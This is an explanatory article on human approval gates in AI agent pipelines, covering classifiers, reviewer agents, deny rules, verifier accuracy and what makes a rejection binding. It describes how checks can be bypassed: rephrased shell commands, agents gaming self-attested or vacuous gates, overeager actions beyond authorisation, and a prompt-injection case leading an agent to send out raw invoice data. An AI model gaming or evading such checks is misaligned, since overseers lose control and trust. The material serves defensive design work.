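# Human oversight gates in AI agent pipelines: approval, rejection and promotion

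## What a human oversight gate is and where it sits

A human oversight gate is a point in an AI agent's workflow where work stops until a person approves, changes or rejects it. Such gates are older than agents; many software teams have long required a colleague to read a programmer's change before it can proceed. But agents produce commands, code and decisions faster than people can read them, so an organisation has to choose which ones a person sees and what happens to the rest.

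### Agents, pipelines, candidates and checks

An AI agent is a program in which a generative model chooses actions and carries them out through tools. NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a notice from the US standards agency, defines an agent as at least one generative model plus "scaffolding" software that equips the model with tools for a range of discretionary actions. IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), the Singapore government's guidance, says there is no agreed definition, but that agents commonly plan and act with some independence, over several steps, towards a goal that a user sets. The tools matter most for oversight because an agent that can write to a customer database may change a record wrongly before anyone can step in, whereas a chatbot's wrong answer has no effect until somebody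 acts on it.

An agent pipeline is the chain of steps between a person's request and its effect. One model may perform every step, but *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi, 2026) describes pipelines with separate model-driven roles for planning, executing and evaluating. An error at one step can carry through to later ones. In an example from IMDA, one agent invents an inventory figure, which leads later agents to order too much stock. A person reviewing the work at an early gate would see the figure, while a person at a gate at the end would see only the order, which might look reasonable.

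At a human oversight gate, a person must decide on a candidate before it can take effect. A candidate is whatever is waiting for a decision, which may be an action, a piece of finished work, or a new version of the agent itself. An automated check is a test, rule, classifier or second model that passes, blocks or escalates a candidate (sends it to a person) without human involvement. In *A Unified Policy Architecture (UPA)* (2026), a design for controlling company agents, the agent can initiate an operation, but only the organisation can authorise its execution. At the gate in that design, approval lets execution continue, rejection ends it, and a timeout either ends it or keeps it on hold. Whether a rejection stops the agent depends on how the surrounding software enforces it.

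In September 2026, the code-hosting company GitHub began letting its Copilot model approve code changes (GitHub, *Copilot code review can now approve pull requests*, 2026). The option is off by default. Once an administrator turns it on, the model's approval counts towards the number that a project requires, and the administrator can limit it to certain files. Such an approval is an automated check, so a rule that requires one approval no longer proves that a person reviewed the change.

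Gates are common in deployed products. Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026 and found that 15 let users approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. Similar numbers let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, or write rules for the agent to follow. Boundaries and rules limit what the agent may do but do not by themselves make it wait for a decision.

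### Three decisions: an action, a piece of work, a promotion

The smallest thing a gate can review is a single action. CodeBuddy, a coding agent from the Chinese company Tencent, by default needs a person's approval before it edits files, runs shell commands (typed instructions to the operating system), makes network requests or uses external tools, according to Rajah & Tann's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI Updated with Case Studies*, a law firm's summary of the revised Singapore guidance. CodeBuddy also explains complex commands in plain English so that reviewers who cannot read them can still judge them. Outside programming, a customer-service agent might propose a $400 refund for a lost parcel, and an employee would see the order, the amount and the reason before the refund is paid.

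Whether an action needs human approval can depend on details such as where an agent writes a file. *PegasusAI Studio* (2026) describes a platform where coding agents help researchers run scientific computations. The agents may edit files in the user's own project folders without asking, but they must ask before writing anywhere else in the user's home directory, because a change to an agent's own configuration file could loosen its permissions. They must always get approval before submitting a computation, even from users who have switched off confirmation for routine commands.

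Accepting finished work is a different judgement, because the reviewer of a code change, for example, sees the product of many actions that have already run and has to decide whether the whole is fit to use. The same holds for written work, such as the clinical audit described in *READY or Not* (Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues, 2026). An agent reads a patient's record, decides whether the patient developed a kidney injury within 48 hours of a CT scan, and returns a verdict with its evidence. Somebody must then decide which completed audits the hospital accepts automatically and which go to a clinician. A correct verdict may not be enough, because the agent could have reached it by looking at the wrong time window. Chatrath and colleagues therefore allow the definition of success to include the evidence and procedure as well as the answer.

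Promotion applies to an agent's future work. In a version promotion, a new model, prompt, tool set or skill (a packaged procedure that the agent can reuse) replaces the old one in production. In an autonomy promotion, the agent stays the same but people review one kind of action less than before. For example, the shop with the refund agent might put a rewritten prompt into production, or let the existing agent pay refunds under $50 without approval. The most independent setting in *PegasusAI Studio*, "autopilot", lets the agent act without confirmation, but the operators have not yet moved any class of action to it.

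Promotion is riskier than a single approval because it covers future actions that nobody will review first. An employee who wrongly approves one refund loses that sum, but a manager who wrongly approves the $50 rule lets through every bad refund it covers. No single candidate can justify a promotion, so it has to rest on a record of many earlier decisions. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), a textbook, suggests tracking approvals and considering promotion for any type of action that users always approve. An approval record alone is weak evidence, because users who click "approve" without reading leave the same record as users who read carefully and agree.

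### Three placements

*Externalization in LLM Agents* (Zhou, Chai and colleagues, 2026), a review of the software around language models, identifies three common places for human intervention: before an action, after the work, and wherever a risk signal appears.

Approval before an action suits steps that can't be undone. IMDA recommends it for permanent deletions, payments, outgoing messages, and high-stakes decisions in fields such as medicine and law. To limit the number of prompts, designers usually filter actions through rules before asking a person. The "approval gate" pattern in *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* (2026) first applies rules that forbid dangerous actions, then rules that allow low-risk ones, and leaves only the remainder to a human. Dayos, an automation company whose IT-support agent appears in the Rajah & Tann summary, divides its tickets similarly.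 The agent resets passwords by itself, proposes moderately risky fixes for a person to approve, and cannot change anyone's permissions.

Reviewing an agent's work after it is finished but before it takes effect requires somewhere to hold the work in the meantime. A code change can wait in a separate branch (a parallel copy of the project) until somebody merges it, and an email can wait as a draft. Review at this point interrupts the agent less than asking for approval at every step, and it gives the reviewer a whole result to judge. However, it protects only against effects that the system has held back. If the agent deletes a live database while preparing a code change, reviewing the change afterwards cannot prevent the deletion.

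Under the third placement, escalation, the agent runs freely until a signal triggers human review. Zhou and colleagues list sensitive data, irreversible operations and low confidence as typical signals, and IMDA adds unusual behaviour, such as a delivery route twice as long as the median. The agent's own estimate of its uncertainty is a poor trigger, and Atlassian's guide *Human-in-the-loop patterns for AI agents in Jira* advises teams to define triggers themselves instead of relying on it, such as missing context, a change above a set size or a step across a policy boundary. Escalation saves the most human time of the three placements but depends most on automated checks, because a fault that sets off no signal never reaches a person.

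### Gates and monitoring

Monitoring means watching an agent without making it wait. Atlassian uses the common terms for this difference: with a human "in the loop", the agent proposes and pauses; with a human "on the loop", it acts while a person watches and may step in; with a human "out of the loop", people only review logs and audits afterwards. The phrase "human oversight" covers much of this range. Mitchell and colleagues define it as the mechanisms through which people monitor, validate, intervene in or override an automated system. A company can therefore truthfully claim human oversight even if its agents never wait for anyone.

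If the person does nothing, a gate holds the candidate where it is, while monitoring lets it go ahead. By this test, some so-called gates are not gates. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* describes a "soft gate" for actions it classes as recoverable, where the agent proceeds and the user is notified and can undo the result. Its examples include sending an email, which IMDA classes as irreversible. IMDA's classification is more accurate, since an apology can follow an email but cannot unsend it. A timeout that lets the action go ahead when nobody answers can have the same effect as a soft gate, because the action is held only if a reviewer responds in time.

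The two arrangements work together, and monitoring can trigger a gate. IMDA suggests that low-priority alerts wait for a scheduled review, while serious ones halt the agent until a person has assessed the case. CodeBuddy's monitor similarly requires fresh approval for suspicious commands, even if the user has approved them in advance.

### One code change from proposal to release

In a hypothetical example, an online shop keeps its code on GitHub, and its checkout accepts the same discount code twice. A developer, Amira, assigns the bug to Copilot's cloud agent. The agent writes a fix in a temporary environment and opens a pull request, which is a proposal to merge a change into the main code. The session log already shows the agent's reasoning and the tools it used. Each commit, or saved set of edits, is signed, names Copilot as author and Amira as co-author, and links back to the log, as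 GitHub's *Managing agent sessions* explains.

The pull request begins as a draft, and Amira cannot approve it. Microsoft's *Assigning, tracking, and troubleshooting Copilot Cloud Agent tasks* explains that whoever asked for the work should not also provide the independent review. The shop's automated tests may have access to passwords and keys, so by default GitHub waits for a person to inspect the change and click a button to run them. Amira's colleague Ben inspects the change and starts the tests. They pass, and their results become part of the pull request.

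Ben then reads the code. The fix treats "SPRING" and "spring" as different discount codes, so a customer can still enter one and then the other, and none of the tests tries this. GitHub lets a reviewer comment, approve, or request changes. Ben requests changes and explains the fault beside the line that causes it. The pull request's timeline keeps the decision and the discussion. The shop requires reviews on its main branch, so anyone who now tries to merge the change gets an error message. However, GitHub's *About protected branches* notes that administrators can bypass such rules unless the project forbids it.

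Amira passes Ben's comment to the agent, which changes the program to convert every code to lower case before comparing and adds a test with mixed capitals. The timeline shows the agent resuming work, its new commits and, after Ben reruns the tests, the new results. When Ben approves, GitHub records his approval with the exact state of the diff, the line-by-line comparison of old and new code. If the shop has turned on the relevant setting, any later change to the diff cancels the approval.

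The merged code is not live yet. The shop has a rule, like those described in GitHub's *Deployments and environments*, that holds each release until a named reviewer approves it. Carla, who runs the shop's servers, approves this one with a short comment, and the release goes out. If she had rejected it, the release process would have failed, according to GitHub's *Reviewing deployments*. The trail now runs from Amira's request to Carla's approval, with two versions of the fix and the reason they differ. It cannot show how carefully Ben or Carla read. Atlassian similarly says that counting approvals establishes that a human was present, but not that the human caught anything.

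The rejection also led to a new test, so the shop no longer needs Ben to notice this particular mistake. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* (2026) reports the same process in a real project, where failures led to changes in the code and in the tests and instructions for later development.

### Two meanings of "coverage"

A team that adds tests in this way would say its coverage has improved. "Coverage" has a second meaning in work on agents, and confusing the two can lead to bad decisions about review.

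Check coverage is the share of real faults that the automated checks detect, though usage varies somewhat. *Blind to What They Can Fix* (2026), a study of programs with checks that agents wrote for themselves, applies the term to how much of the recorded behaviour the checks examine, and attributes most missed failures to checks that examined too little. *A Case Study in Assuring AI-Written Software* counts how many items on a list already had a check. A check can still miss the fault, as when several monitors in that project confirmed that backup steps had happened but not that a usable backup existed. The project's operator therefore had targeted failures recreated to see whether the tests would fail.

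The other meaning of "coverage" comes from research on selective prediction, where a model may decline to answer and coverage is the share of cases it answers. For agents, this is the autonomous share, the proportion of candidates that no person reviews. The remaining proportion is the review rate. In the clinical audits of Chatrath and colleagues, the autonomous share is the proportion of verdicts that the hospital accepts without a clinician's review.

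Suppose an agent produces 100 code changes in a week and ten contain a fault. The automated checks detect six of the ten faulty changes, so check coverage is 60 percent. People review 30 changes, so the autonomous share is 70 percent. If the team then reviews only ten changes a week, the autonomous share rises to 90 percent, but check coverage stays at 60 percent. Someone who reads "coverage rose to 90 percent" in a status report could easily think protection had improved, even though the only change is that people review less.

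## What automated checks catch and what they send to a person

Reviewing few candidates is safe only if the automated checks send the right ones to people. These checks usually run in a fixed order, with simple rules before slower judgements.

### The order of decision

The first step is usually a deny rule, which always blocks a certain kind of action. For example, engineers at the self-driving company Nuro set Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to deny recursive deletes, which erase a folder and everything in it (Vorwerck, 2026, *Running auto mode in production*). Allow rules come next and let through routine actions such as running a project's tests. If no rule applies, a classifier (a model that sorts actions into safe and unsafe) or a grader (a model that judges finished work) can decide, and anything still undecided goes to a person. OpenAI's *Running Codex safely* describes a similar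 approach to network access for its coding agent, Codex. The policy allows expected destinations, blocks unwanted ones and requires approval for unfamiliar ones.

When more than one rule matches an action, Claude Code checks deny rules first, then "ask" rules, which send the action to the user, then allow rules, and applies the first match. In an example from Anthropic's documentation, a user denies all commands for Amazon's cloud service but allows one that lists stored files. The agent still cannot list the files, because a more specific allow rule does not override a deny rule. This is sometimes inconvenient, but it prevents anyone from weakening a ban by adding a permission elsewhere.

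Rules are fast and predictable, but they match the text of a command, and there are many ways to write the same command. A rule against commands that begin with `git push`, which uploads code, does not match `git -C . push`, which does the same thing. Anthropic therefore warns users not to treat such a rule as a security boundary. For restrictions that must hold, it recommends a sandbox, in which the operating system limits the files and networks a program can reach.

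### Reversibility and possible damage

*A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* classifies actions by whether they can be undone and how much damage they would do if wrong, to decide which rule applies to each. Editing a file in a project that keeps earlier versions is low risk on both measures, and deleting a live database is high risk on both. Mixed cases are harder, such as a clumsy email to a colleague, which can't be undone but does little damage, or a wrong price on a shop's website, which is easy to correct but may cost a lot before anyone notices.

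An automated check may deny the most dangerous actions itself instead of sending them to a person. According to OpenAI's *Agent approvals & security*, when Codex uses a second model to review requests, that model can approve low-risk and medium-risk actions, approves high-risk actions only if the user has clearly authorised them, and denies critical-risk actions. Automatic denial makes sense when there is hardly ever a good reason for an action, since asking a person mainly creates an opportunity to approve it by mistake. Human judgement is more useful when the same action may be right or wrong depending on what the user wants.

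Whether an action goes to a person can also depend on where it takes effect. Claude Code checks the destination before uploading code, because uploading to a team's private repository is routine but uploading the same code to a public one may leak it. Anthropic's *Claude Approvals* describes a tool that applies this idea to finished code. A policy file sets how many people must approve a change to each part of a project and where the model Claude may approve changes. If several rules apply, the tool uses the strictest one. It reads the policy from the project's main version, so a proposed change cannot relax the rules for its own approval.

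Individual users also choose which actions to review themselves. Vorwerck reports that a manager at the healthcare company Garner Health configured Claude Code not to automatically approve messages to other people. An engineer at the payroll company Gusto lets the classifier handle most work but checks every action by hand when the agent touches production infrastructure.

### Claude Code's auto mode

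In manual mode, Claude Code asks the user before most file edits, shell commands and network requests. In auto mode, a classifier reviews actions in the user's place. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that new sessions for individual and team subscribers would start in auto mode, and an October update announced the same default for most Claude apps. According to Anthropic's *Permission modes*, recent versions of Claude Code start in auto mode on every plan when a person is using the terminal or the VS Code editor.

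Claude Code first applies the user's own deny, ask and allow rules to each action. It then lets through most read-only actions, as well as edits to files in the working directory, which the user can inspect and reverse later. Most other actions, including web requests and many shell commands, go to the classifier. So do changes to protected files, such as the agent's own settings, even if an allow rule covers them.

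When a user enters auto mode, Claude Code suspends any allow rule broad enough to let the agent run arbitrary code, such as one that permits every Python command, and restores it when the user leaves. Otherwise, the agent could write a Python script that deletes files and run it without review by the classifier. Broad rules are common because they stop the prompts in manual mode. About half of active command-line users had written an allow rule for shell commands by June 2026, and many of these rules permitted almost anything. Narrow rules, such as permission to run `npm test`, stay in force in auto mode. Even a narrow rule can let through a harmful option that its author did not foresee, so Anthropic offers a setting that sends nearly all shell commands to the classifier, though this delays each command.

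Claude Code sends the classifier the user's messages, the project's standing instructions and the agent's actions, apart from simple lookups. It leaves out the agent's explanations and the results of its actions. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode*, an engineering article from March 2026, explains that the explanations could contain a persuasive but false justification, such as a claim that the user had already agreed, and the results could contain hostile instructions from a web page. In Anthropic's tests, including this material also made the classifier worse at detecting "overeager" actions, in which the agent tries to help but goes beyond what the user authorised.

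Because of this omission, if the agent proposes to cancel a computing job that the user never named, the classifier cannot tell whether the agent looked up the job's number or invented it. Anthropic has since supplied some of the missing context in other ways. For example, before a command that would discard unsaved changes to a project, Claude Code checks whether there are any and gives the classifier the result.

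The classifier applies hard denials first, and neither an exception nor a direct request from the user can override them. The built-in hard denial covers sending code or secrets to an outside destination. A user who wants to do this must leave auto mode or run the command personally. Soft denials cover destructive actions such as a force-push, which can overwrite a project's shared history. A written exception or a specific request can override a soft denial. "Force-push this branch" is specific enough to authorise a force-push, but "clean up the repo" is not. A company can't enforce an absolute ban with soft denials, because a developer can add a personal exception.

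When the classifier blocks an action, the agent receives the reason and looks for a safer method or asks the user, so the decision usually does not go to a person. After three blocks in a row or twenty in a session, Claude Code returns to manual approval. If the user approves the waiting action, auto mode resumes. When Claude Code runs as a background job and cannot ask anyone, the agent skips the blocked action and continues.

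These limits help when an agent keeps trying to do something forbidden, or when the classifier lacks information about a company's systems and keeps blocking harmless work. They do not help when the classifier approves a harmful action, because there is no block to count. A team that always wants a person to decide on a certain action, such as uploading code, has to write an ask rule for it.

### Codex's approval settings

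Codex relies more heavily on a sandbox. By default, when it runs on a user's computer, it can edit files and run commands inside the current workspace without asking, but it has no network access and must request approval to go beyond these limits. Work inside the sandbox continues without review, so the user has to make sure the sandbox contains nothing the agent must not damage.

By default, requests to go beyond the sandbox go to the user. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes an alternative setting that sends eligible requests to a separate reviewer agent and leaves the sandbox unchanged. OpenAI says on its alignment blog that it separates the two agents because the main agent is optimised to finish the user's task, which creates pressure to treat an approval as another obstacle, whereas the reviewer's only job is to decide whether the action should run.

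In August 2026, OpenAI added a command-line option that lets Codex users hand approvals to the reviewer agent without editing the configuration file (Vaughan, 2026, *Codex CLI v0.147.0*). By the end of that month, it had retired the "untrusted" policy, under which Codex asked before running any command not known to be safe. It had also removed `--full-auto`, a shortcut for working in the sandbox without approval prompts, according to *Codex CLI Permission Hardening* (Vaughan, 2026). Users can still turn off approval prompts through other settings.

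The Codex reviewer receives more information than Claude Code's classifier does. It gets the agent's visible messages and the results of its actions, but not its hidden reasoning. This lets it check where a job number came from, but also exposes it to misleading explanations and hostile text. No published test isolates the effect of this difference. In an outside comparison commissioned by Anthropic, hostile instructions never succeeded against three Claude models in auto mode, but succeeded in 5.83 percent of attempts against an OpenAI model with Codex's automatic review. Most of that gap probably comes from the models, because such attacks succeeded only 0.09 percent of the time on average against Anthropic's latest models even with permission checks off. Comparing two settings for the same OpenAI model is more informative. Attacks succeeded 19.03 percent of the time with full access and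 5.83 percent with automatic review. OpenAI has since released a new version of the reviewer.

Codex also interrupts an agent's current turn (its work on one user request) after three denials in a row or ten among the last fifty reviews. If the reviewer denied every tenth request, Codex would never reach its limit, because fifty reviews would contain only five denials. Claude Code would return to manual approval after 200 reviews, when total denials reached twenty. Claude Code's limit is better at catching denials that accumulate slowly, although in a long session it may also interrupt an agent that has done nothing unusual.

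### Measuring check coverage

To measure check coverage, a team runs the checks on candidates it knows to be faulty and counts how many they detect. It also needs candidates it knows to be sound, because a check that rejected everything would have perfect coverage but be useless.

Zhang, Xu and Chen (2026), in *How Do Agent Harnesses Create Value?*, measured both kinds of error in a simulated retail business where agents handled customer-service tasks such as returns, exchanges and order changes. When an agent finished, a hidden scoring program recorded whether the result was correct. A verifier (a second call to the same model) then read up to eight of the latest messages and decided whether the task was complete. Comparing the verifier's decisions with the scores shows how often it was right across 229 attempts.

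| | Verifier rejected | Verifier did not reject | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Faulty attempts | 83 | 54 | 137 |
| Correct attempts | 16 | 76 | 92 |

The verifier detected 83 of 137 faulty attempts, a check coverage of 61 percent and a miss rate of 39 percent. It wrongly rejected 16 of 92 correct attempts, or 17 percent. Without the verifier, the system would have accepted faulty work as complete in 57 percent of all attempts. The verifier reduced this to 21 percent. If the business sent every rejection to a person, that person would review 43 percent of the attempts, and 54 of the 130 that nobody reviewed would be faulty. The agent had not reported six of those 54 as finished, so the business would have had another warning about them.

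A missed fault might leave a customer without a replacement or lead the shop to refund the wrong item. A wrongful rejection takes staff time and delays a customer whose request the agent handled correctly. Suppose that reviewing a rejection costs $5 and the reviewer always decides correctly. Reviewing the 99 rejections would cost $495 and prevent 83 errors, so the check would pay for itself if an average error cost more than about $6. Zhang and colleagues consider losses of $2 per error, at which the review would cost more than it saved, and $200 per error, at which it would prevent $16,600 of losses. Their formula leaves out the cost of wrongful rejections because it counts a correct attempt as a success even if the verifier rejected it. The verifier itself added less than one cent per attempt.

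The verifier also ran only after the agent had finished, so a rejection did not reverse a refund or an order cancellation. If an employee saw a wrongful rejection and repeated the task, the customer might receive a second refund. The reviewer of a rejected attempt therefore needs to see what the agent has already changed. The verifier did not have this information because it read only messages and had no access to the shop's database.

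A verifier that rejects the same share of faulty attempts in two domains may still reject different shares of correct ones. In a smaller trial with airline bookings, the verifier again rejected 61 percent of the faulty attempts (25 of 41), but it also rejected 41 percent of the correct ones (7 of 17). The second figure is very uncertain because it comes from only 17 attempts. Even so, a team that assumed the retail result applied generally could badly underestimate how much correct airline work the verifier would hold up.

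A stricter check usually catches more faults but also blocks more good work, as Anthropic's March tests of auto mode show. The classifier works in two stages. The first gives a quick yes or no and is instructed to block when in doubt. On its own, it blocked 8.5 percent of 10,000 ordinary actions by Anthropic employees and missed 6.6 percent of 52 real overeager actions. The second stage reasons at more length about the blocked actions and can release them. This reduced wrongful blocks to 0.4 percent but raised the miss rate to 17 percent. The second stage therefore spared about 810 of the 10,000 ordinary actions from being blocked, but let through about five more of the 52 overeager ones.

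In most of the missed cases that Anthropic examined, the classifier correctly identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said as consent. For example, it counted a request to "clean up the PR" as permission for a force-push. Anthropic tried rewriting the classifier's instructions but found no version that gained more than it lost. Someone else reading the same exchange might make the same mistake, but the user who wrote the request would know what it meant.

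A miss rate applies only to the set of faults it was measured on. The 17 percent figure comes from only 52 actions, so the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from roughly 9 to 30 percent. The set also includes only actions that an employee refused or someone flagged afterwards, so it leaves out any that nobody noticed. The same classifier missed 5.7 percent of 1,000 artificial attempts to send data outside the company. In later testing by the safety company Apollo Research, the miss rate fell from 12 percent to 7 percent after Anthropic strengthened the classifier. These cases were deliberately difficult, and Anthropic warns against reading 7 percent as the rate in normal use. Anthropic used yet another set to compare the classifier with 1,053 paid testers, who caught far fewer dangerous commands.

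### What tests miss

Software tests are the most common automated check on finished code, but they detect only the faults that somebody thought to test for, as with the shop's discount codes. METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI systems, examined how much tests miss. Its paper *Many SWE-bench-Passing PRs Would Not Be Merged into Main* (2026) compares test results with the decisions of maintainers, who choose which changes enter a software project.

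The tasks came from SWE-bench Verified, a collection of 500 real problems from open-source projects, each with tests that check whether a fix works. Four maintainers from three of the projects reviewed 296 changes that five AI models had written. Of these, 265 had passed the tests. The maintainers did not know whether a person or a model had written a change. They accepted each change or requested revisions, and gave their main reason.

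Maintainers do not always agree with one another, so METR also gave them 47 human-written changes that the projects had already accepted. The maintainers accepted only 68 percent of these. METR therefore expressed each model's result as a share of the human result, so a model with 34 percent of its changes accepted would score 50 percent. Even after this adjustment, the models scored on average 24 percentage points lower with the maintainers than with the tests. The maintainers would have rejected roughly half of the changes that passed the tests.

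Some of the rejected changes did not solve the original problem or broke other parts of the program. Others worked but were badly written or ignored the project's conventions. These faults may do no harm at release but still make the next change slower and riskier. Tests rarely catch them, so a team that lets an agent merge any code that passes will accumulate them without knowing.

The study probably exaggerates the problem for current agents. Its newest model was Claude Sonnet 4.5, from 2025, and each agent had only one attempt, whereas a human programmer could normally respond to a reviewer's comments. METR says that better instructions might fix many of the faults. The maintainers also worked without the automated tools they normally use. OpenAI's *Why we no longer evaluate SWE-bench Verified* adds that scores on this collection increasingly reflect how much of it was in a model's training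 data. The exact gap is therefore out of date, but a test still checks only what its author wrote it to check.

Tests can also reject good work. The maintainers reviewed 31 changes that had failed the tests, covering 27 problems, and found that the tests had rejected a valid solution to one problem. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* explains that programmers often write tests to confirm one specific change, so a different but equally good solution may fail. When an agent's work fails a test, the reviewer may need to consider whether the test is wrong.

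### How automated gates pass bad work

Some checks pass bad work because they never examine it. In *Bounded Loops*, Bhardwaj, Singh and Bhardwaj (2026) tested the automated gates in their own catalogue of agent workflows. These gates, which decide whether an agent's task counts as finished, included 47 defective ones in code that had already shipped and passed review.

Many of the defects were cases of vacuity, in which a check passes because the thing it should examine is missing. Suppose a check requires every source in a report to have a date. A report without any sources passes. If another check looks only for a heading called "Sources", the agent can satisfy both with a heading and nothing underneath. It could also pass some checks by deleting the faulty file. The usual remedy is to require that the content exists before checking its quality.

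A vacuous check can be hard to notice. One of the gates was meant to catch invented legal citations, but it searched for citations using a pattern built from its list of genuine ones. When an agent invented a case in a series of law reports that was not on the list, the search missed the citation, so the gate had nothing to reject. Someone reading the code would see a strict comparison with a list of real cases and could easily conclude that the gate worked.

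A second defect, which Bhardwaj and colleagues call self-attestation, occurs when the agent's own work supplies the value that a check relies on. The check can then miss a problem even if the required content exists and the standard is strict. For example, a check might compare the number of test results in a report with the number of tests the report says the agent ran. An agent that skipped seven of ten tests could write "three tests" and pass. The check has to take the number from somewhere the agent cannot change, such as the log of the program that ran the tests.

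An agent may also be able to change the check itself. By default, Claude Code's classifier blocks attempts to disable a project's automated checks, remove tests that protect security, or approve the agent's own pull requests. It also ignores classifier settings stored in the project folder, since a downloaded project could otherwise set its own permissions. These precautions cover only known ways of interfering. It is safer to keep the check where the agent has no permission to write, as Bhardwaj and colleagues require.

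Adding a model as a second judge alongside a fixed check helps only if the system combines their verdicts correctly. If work must pass both, the combination cannot accept more bad work than the fixed check alone, however poor the model is. It may reject more good work, which then needs another attempt or a person's attention. If passing either is enough, the model can let through work that the fixed check would have stopped.

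After repairing their gates, Bhardwaj and colleagues tested them on 209 pieces of work that they had deliberately damaged, and the gates accepted none. But they had used the same kinds of damage to find the defects they repaired. The same gates, unchanged, accepted 23.3 percent of work damaged in new ways. A team that tests its checks only with faults it has already fixed them to catch will therefore overestimate their coverage, and should keep some faults hidden from whoever writes the checks.

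## What makes a rejection binding

When an automated check sends a candidate to a person, a rejection is useful only if it stops the candidate from taking effect. Suppose the shop's agent proposes a $400 refund and an employee rejects it. If the payment service sends no money without a valid approval, the rejection stops the refund. But if the software only logs the rejection and informs the agent, an agent with its own access to the payment service could still pay, and the employee would see the same screen as in the first case.

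Jarmak (2026), in the technical review *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents*, calls a review "advisory" if it can record a rejection but the action can still go ahead. An effective gate connects the decision to an enforcement point, the part of the system that can block the action. Telling the agent to wait for approval is not enough, because the agent can still act if it loses or misreads the instruction. Amazon Web Services' guidance, *AGENTREL02-BP05 Establish tiered human oversight and approval workflows*, places enforcement at a gateway that every action must pass through before the agent can carry it out.

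### Four conditions for effective oversight

A reviewer must be able to do more than block the action. In *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, Sterz, Hermanns and colleagues (2024) treat reducing risk as the main purpose of oversight. They argue that a person can reduce risk only with causal power, epistemic access, self-control and fitting intentions. Jarmak applies these conditions to coding agents and suggests what to look for in records of real decisions.

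An overseer has causal power if they can make a relevant difference to the system or its effects. What this requires depends on the system, so a factory robot may need a stop button, while someone overseeing a tool that assesses university applications may only need to be able to disregard its advice. Sterz and colleagues don't count "pseudo-options", such as a stop button that doesn't work. A rejected action that runs anyway is the clearest sign that causal power is missing. In the shop's records, this would be a refund rejected at 10:02 and issued at 10:03.

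A reviewer has epistemic access if they know enough to decide well. They need to know what the system is doing, what could go wrong and what each response would do, though they don't need perfect knowledge. A team can test this by asking reviewers what an action will change before they approve it, then comparing their answers with what happens. If reviewers answer wrongly or can't open the logs, they are approving something they don't understand.

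Self-control means that the person can choose any of the available options and carry out the choice. Exhaustion can remove it, and so can work too dull to hold a normal person's attention. Jarmak also includes pressure from the workflow, such as a default answer or an impossibly long queue, while Sterz and colleagues treat time pressure mainly as a threat to causal power and epistemic access. Warning signs include approvals that arrive in bulk at the end of a shift, or faster than anyone could read the requests.

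Fitting intentions are the hardest to observe. The reviewer has to want to reduce the risk while giving proper weight to other people's interests. A hiring manager who must fill a post quickly and also check the selection tool for unfairness has a reason to neglect the second task. Accountability can also backfire, because a reviewer who must write a report after every override may let a bad result stand. Jarmak suggests interviewing reviewers about the risk they believe they are checking. If Ben thinks Carla checks releases for security problems and Carla thinks Ben does, neither is guarding against that risk, even if both are conscientious.

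Sterz and colleagues argue that the first three conditions together make a person morally responsible for reducing the risk. By this argument, a company cannot make a reviewer responsible just by putting their name on a decision. *Don't blame me* (2026), an experiment in which people oversaw drones, found that participants without a meaningful choice felt less knowledgeable and less causally connected to a crash than participants who had a meaningful choice. Jarmak proposes either giving the reviewer the missing authority, information, tools and time, or making someone who already has them responsible.

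Sterz and colleagues propose the four conditions as a conceptual framework. They did not test whether meeting the conditions reduces harm, or specify how much of each is enough in a given setting. The framework is still useful for diagnosis, because each missing condition calls for a different repair. For example, training a reviewer will not help if the stop button is disconnected.

### How the pause works

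To make an agent wait, the surrounding software has to save the agent's place and resume only after a decision. AWS's *AGENTSEC04-BP02 Human-in-the-loop for critical decisions* describes a workflow that issues a token identifying the paused step, then stops. A separate application shows the request to the reviewer and returns the token with a success or failure message. The application holds the credentials for returning the token, so the reviewer never deals with the workflow system directly. The agent must not hold the same credentials, or it could approve its own request.

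In the design described by *Agent-First Tool API* (2026), the agent receives a reference number for the pending request and can work on something else while it waits. If the reviewer refuses, the agent receives the denial and the reviewer's reason, which it can pass on to the user. *Autonomous Action Runtime Management (AARM)* (2026), a specification for controlling agents' actions, also requires anything that depends on the result of a held action to wait. The shop's agent could therefore help other customers while the refund was on hold, but it could not tell this customer that the money was on its way.

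### What the reviewer sees

AWS recommends showing reviewers the proposed action, the agent's reasoning, the likely impact and the history of the task. The agent's reasoning can help but can also mislead, which is why Anthropic withholds it from Claude Code's classifier. A reviewer needs some evidence from outside the agent's account.

The history matters because an action can look harmless by itself. *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a user who asks an agent to send an auditor "summary totals only". A malicious instruction hidden in a supplier's note leads the agent to copy raw invoice data into a file called report.csv. The agent then asks permission to send the file to the auditor. The recipient is correct and the file name is ordinary, so a reviewer who sees only this request has no reason to refuse.

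Hossain and colleagues built an approval screen that repeats the user's original instruction, shows the exact action, and states its combined effect, with links to the supporting events. A separate recorder supplies the facts. They compared this screen with three simpler ones in a study of 80 volunteers, who each decided on six harmless and six unsafe requests. Participants approved 55.0 percent of the unsafe requests when they saw a short description of the action, 43.3 percent when they saw its exact details, 32.5 percent when they also saw the original instruction and a full log in time order, and 24.2 percent with the new screen.

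The study gives good reason to show reviewers more than the next action. Whether the new screen is better than the log, which contained the same facts, is less clear because the adjusted difference of about eight percentage points could be due to chance. The median decision took 33 seconds with the new screen and 16 with the short description, and participants who were shown more evidence approved slightly fewer of the harmless requests. Half of the requests were unsafe, which is probably far more than most reviewers see at work, so the percentages may not apply there.

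### Approving one exact thing

An approval should cover only what the reviewer saw. *Agent-First Tool API* describes saving a snapshot of the whole request, including the tool and its settings, and resuming from that snapshot after approval. *HGC* (2026), a design for keeping control of agents when a company changes AI provider, ties approval to the exact version that will run. For a file or a software release, the system can record a digest, a short code computed from the contents. If the contents change, the digest no longer matches and the approval doesn't apply.

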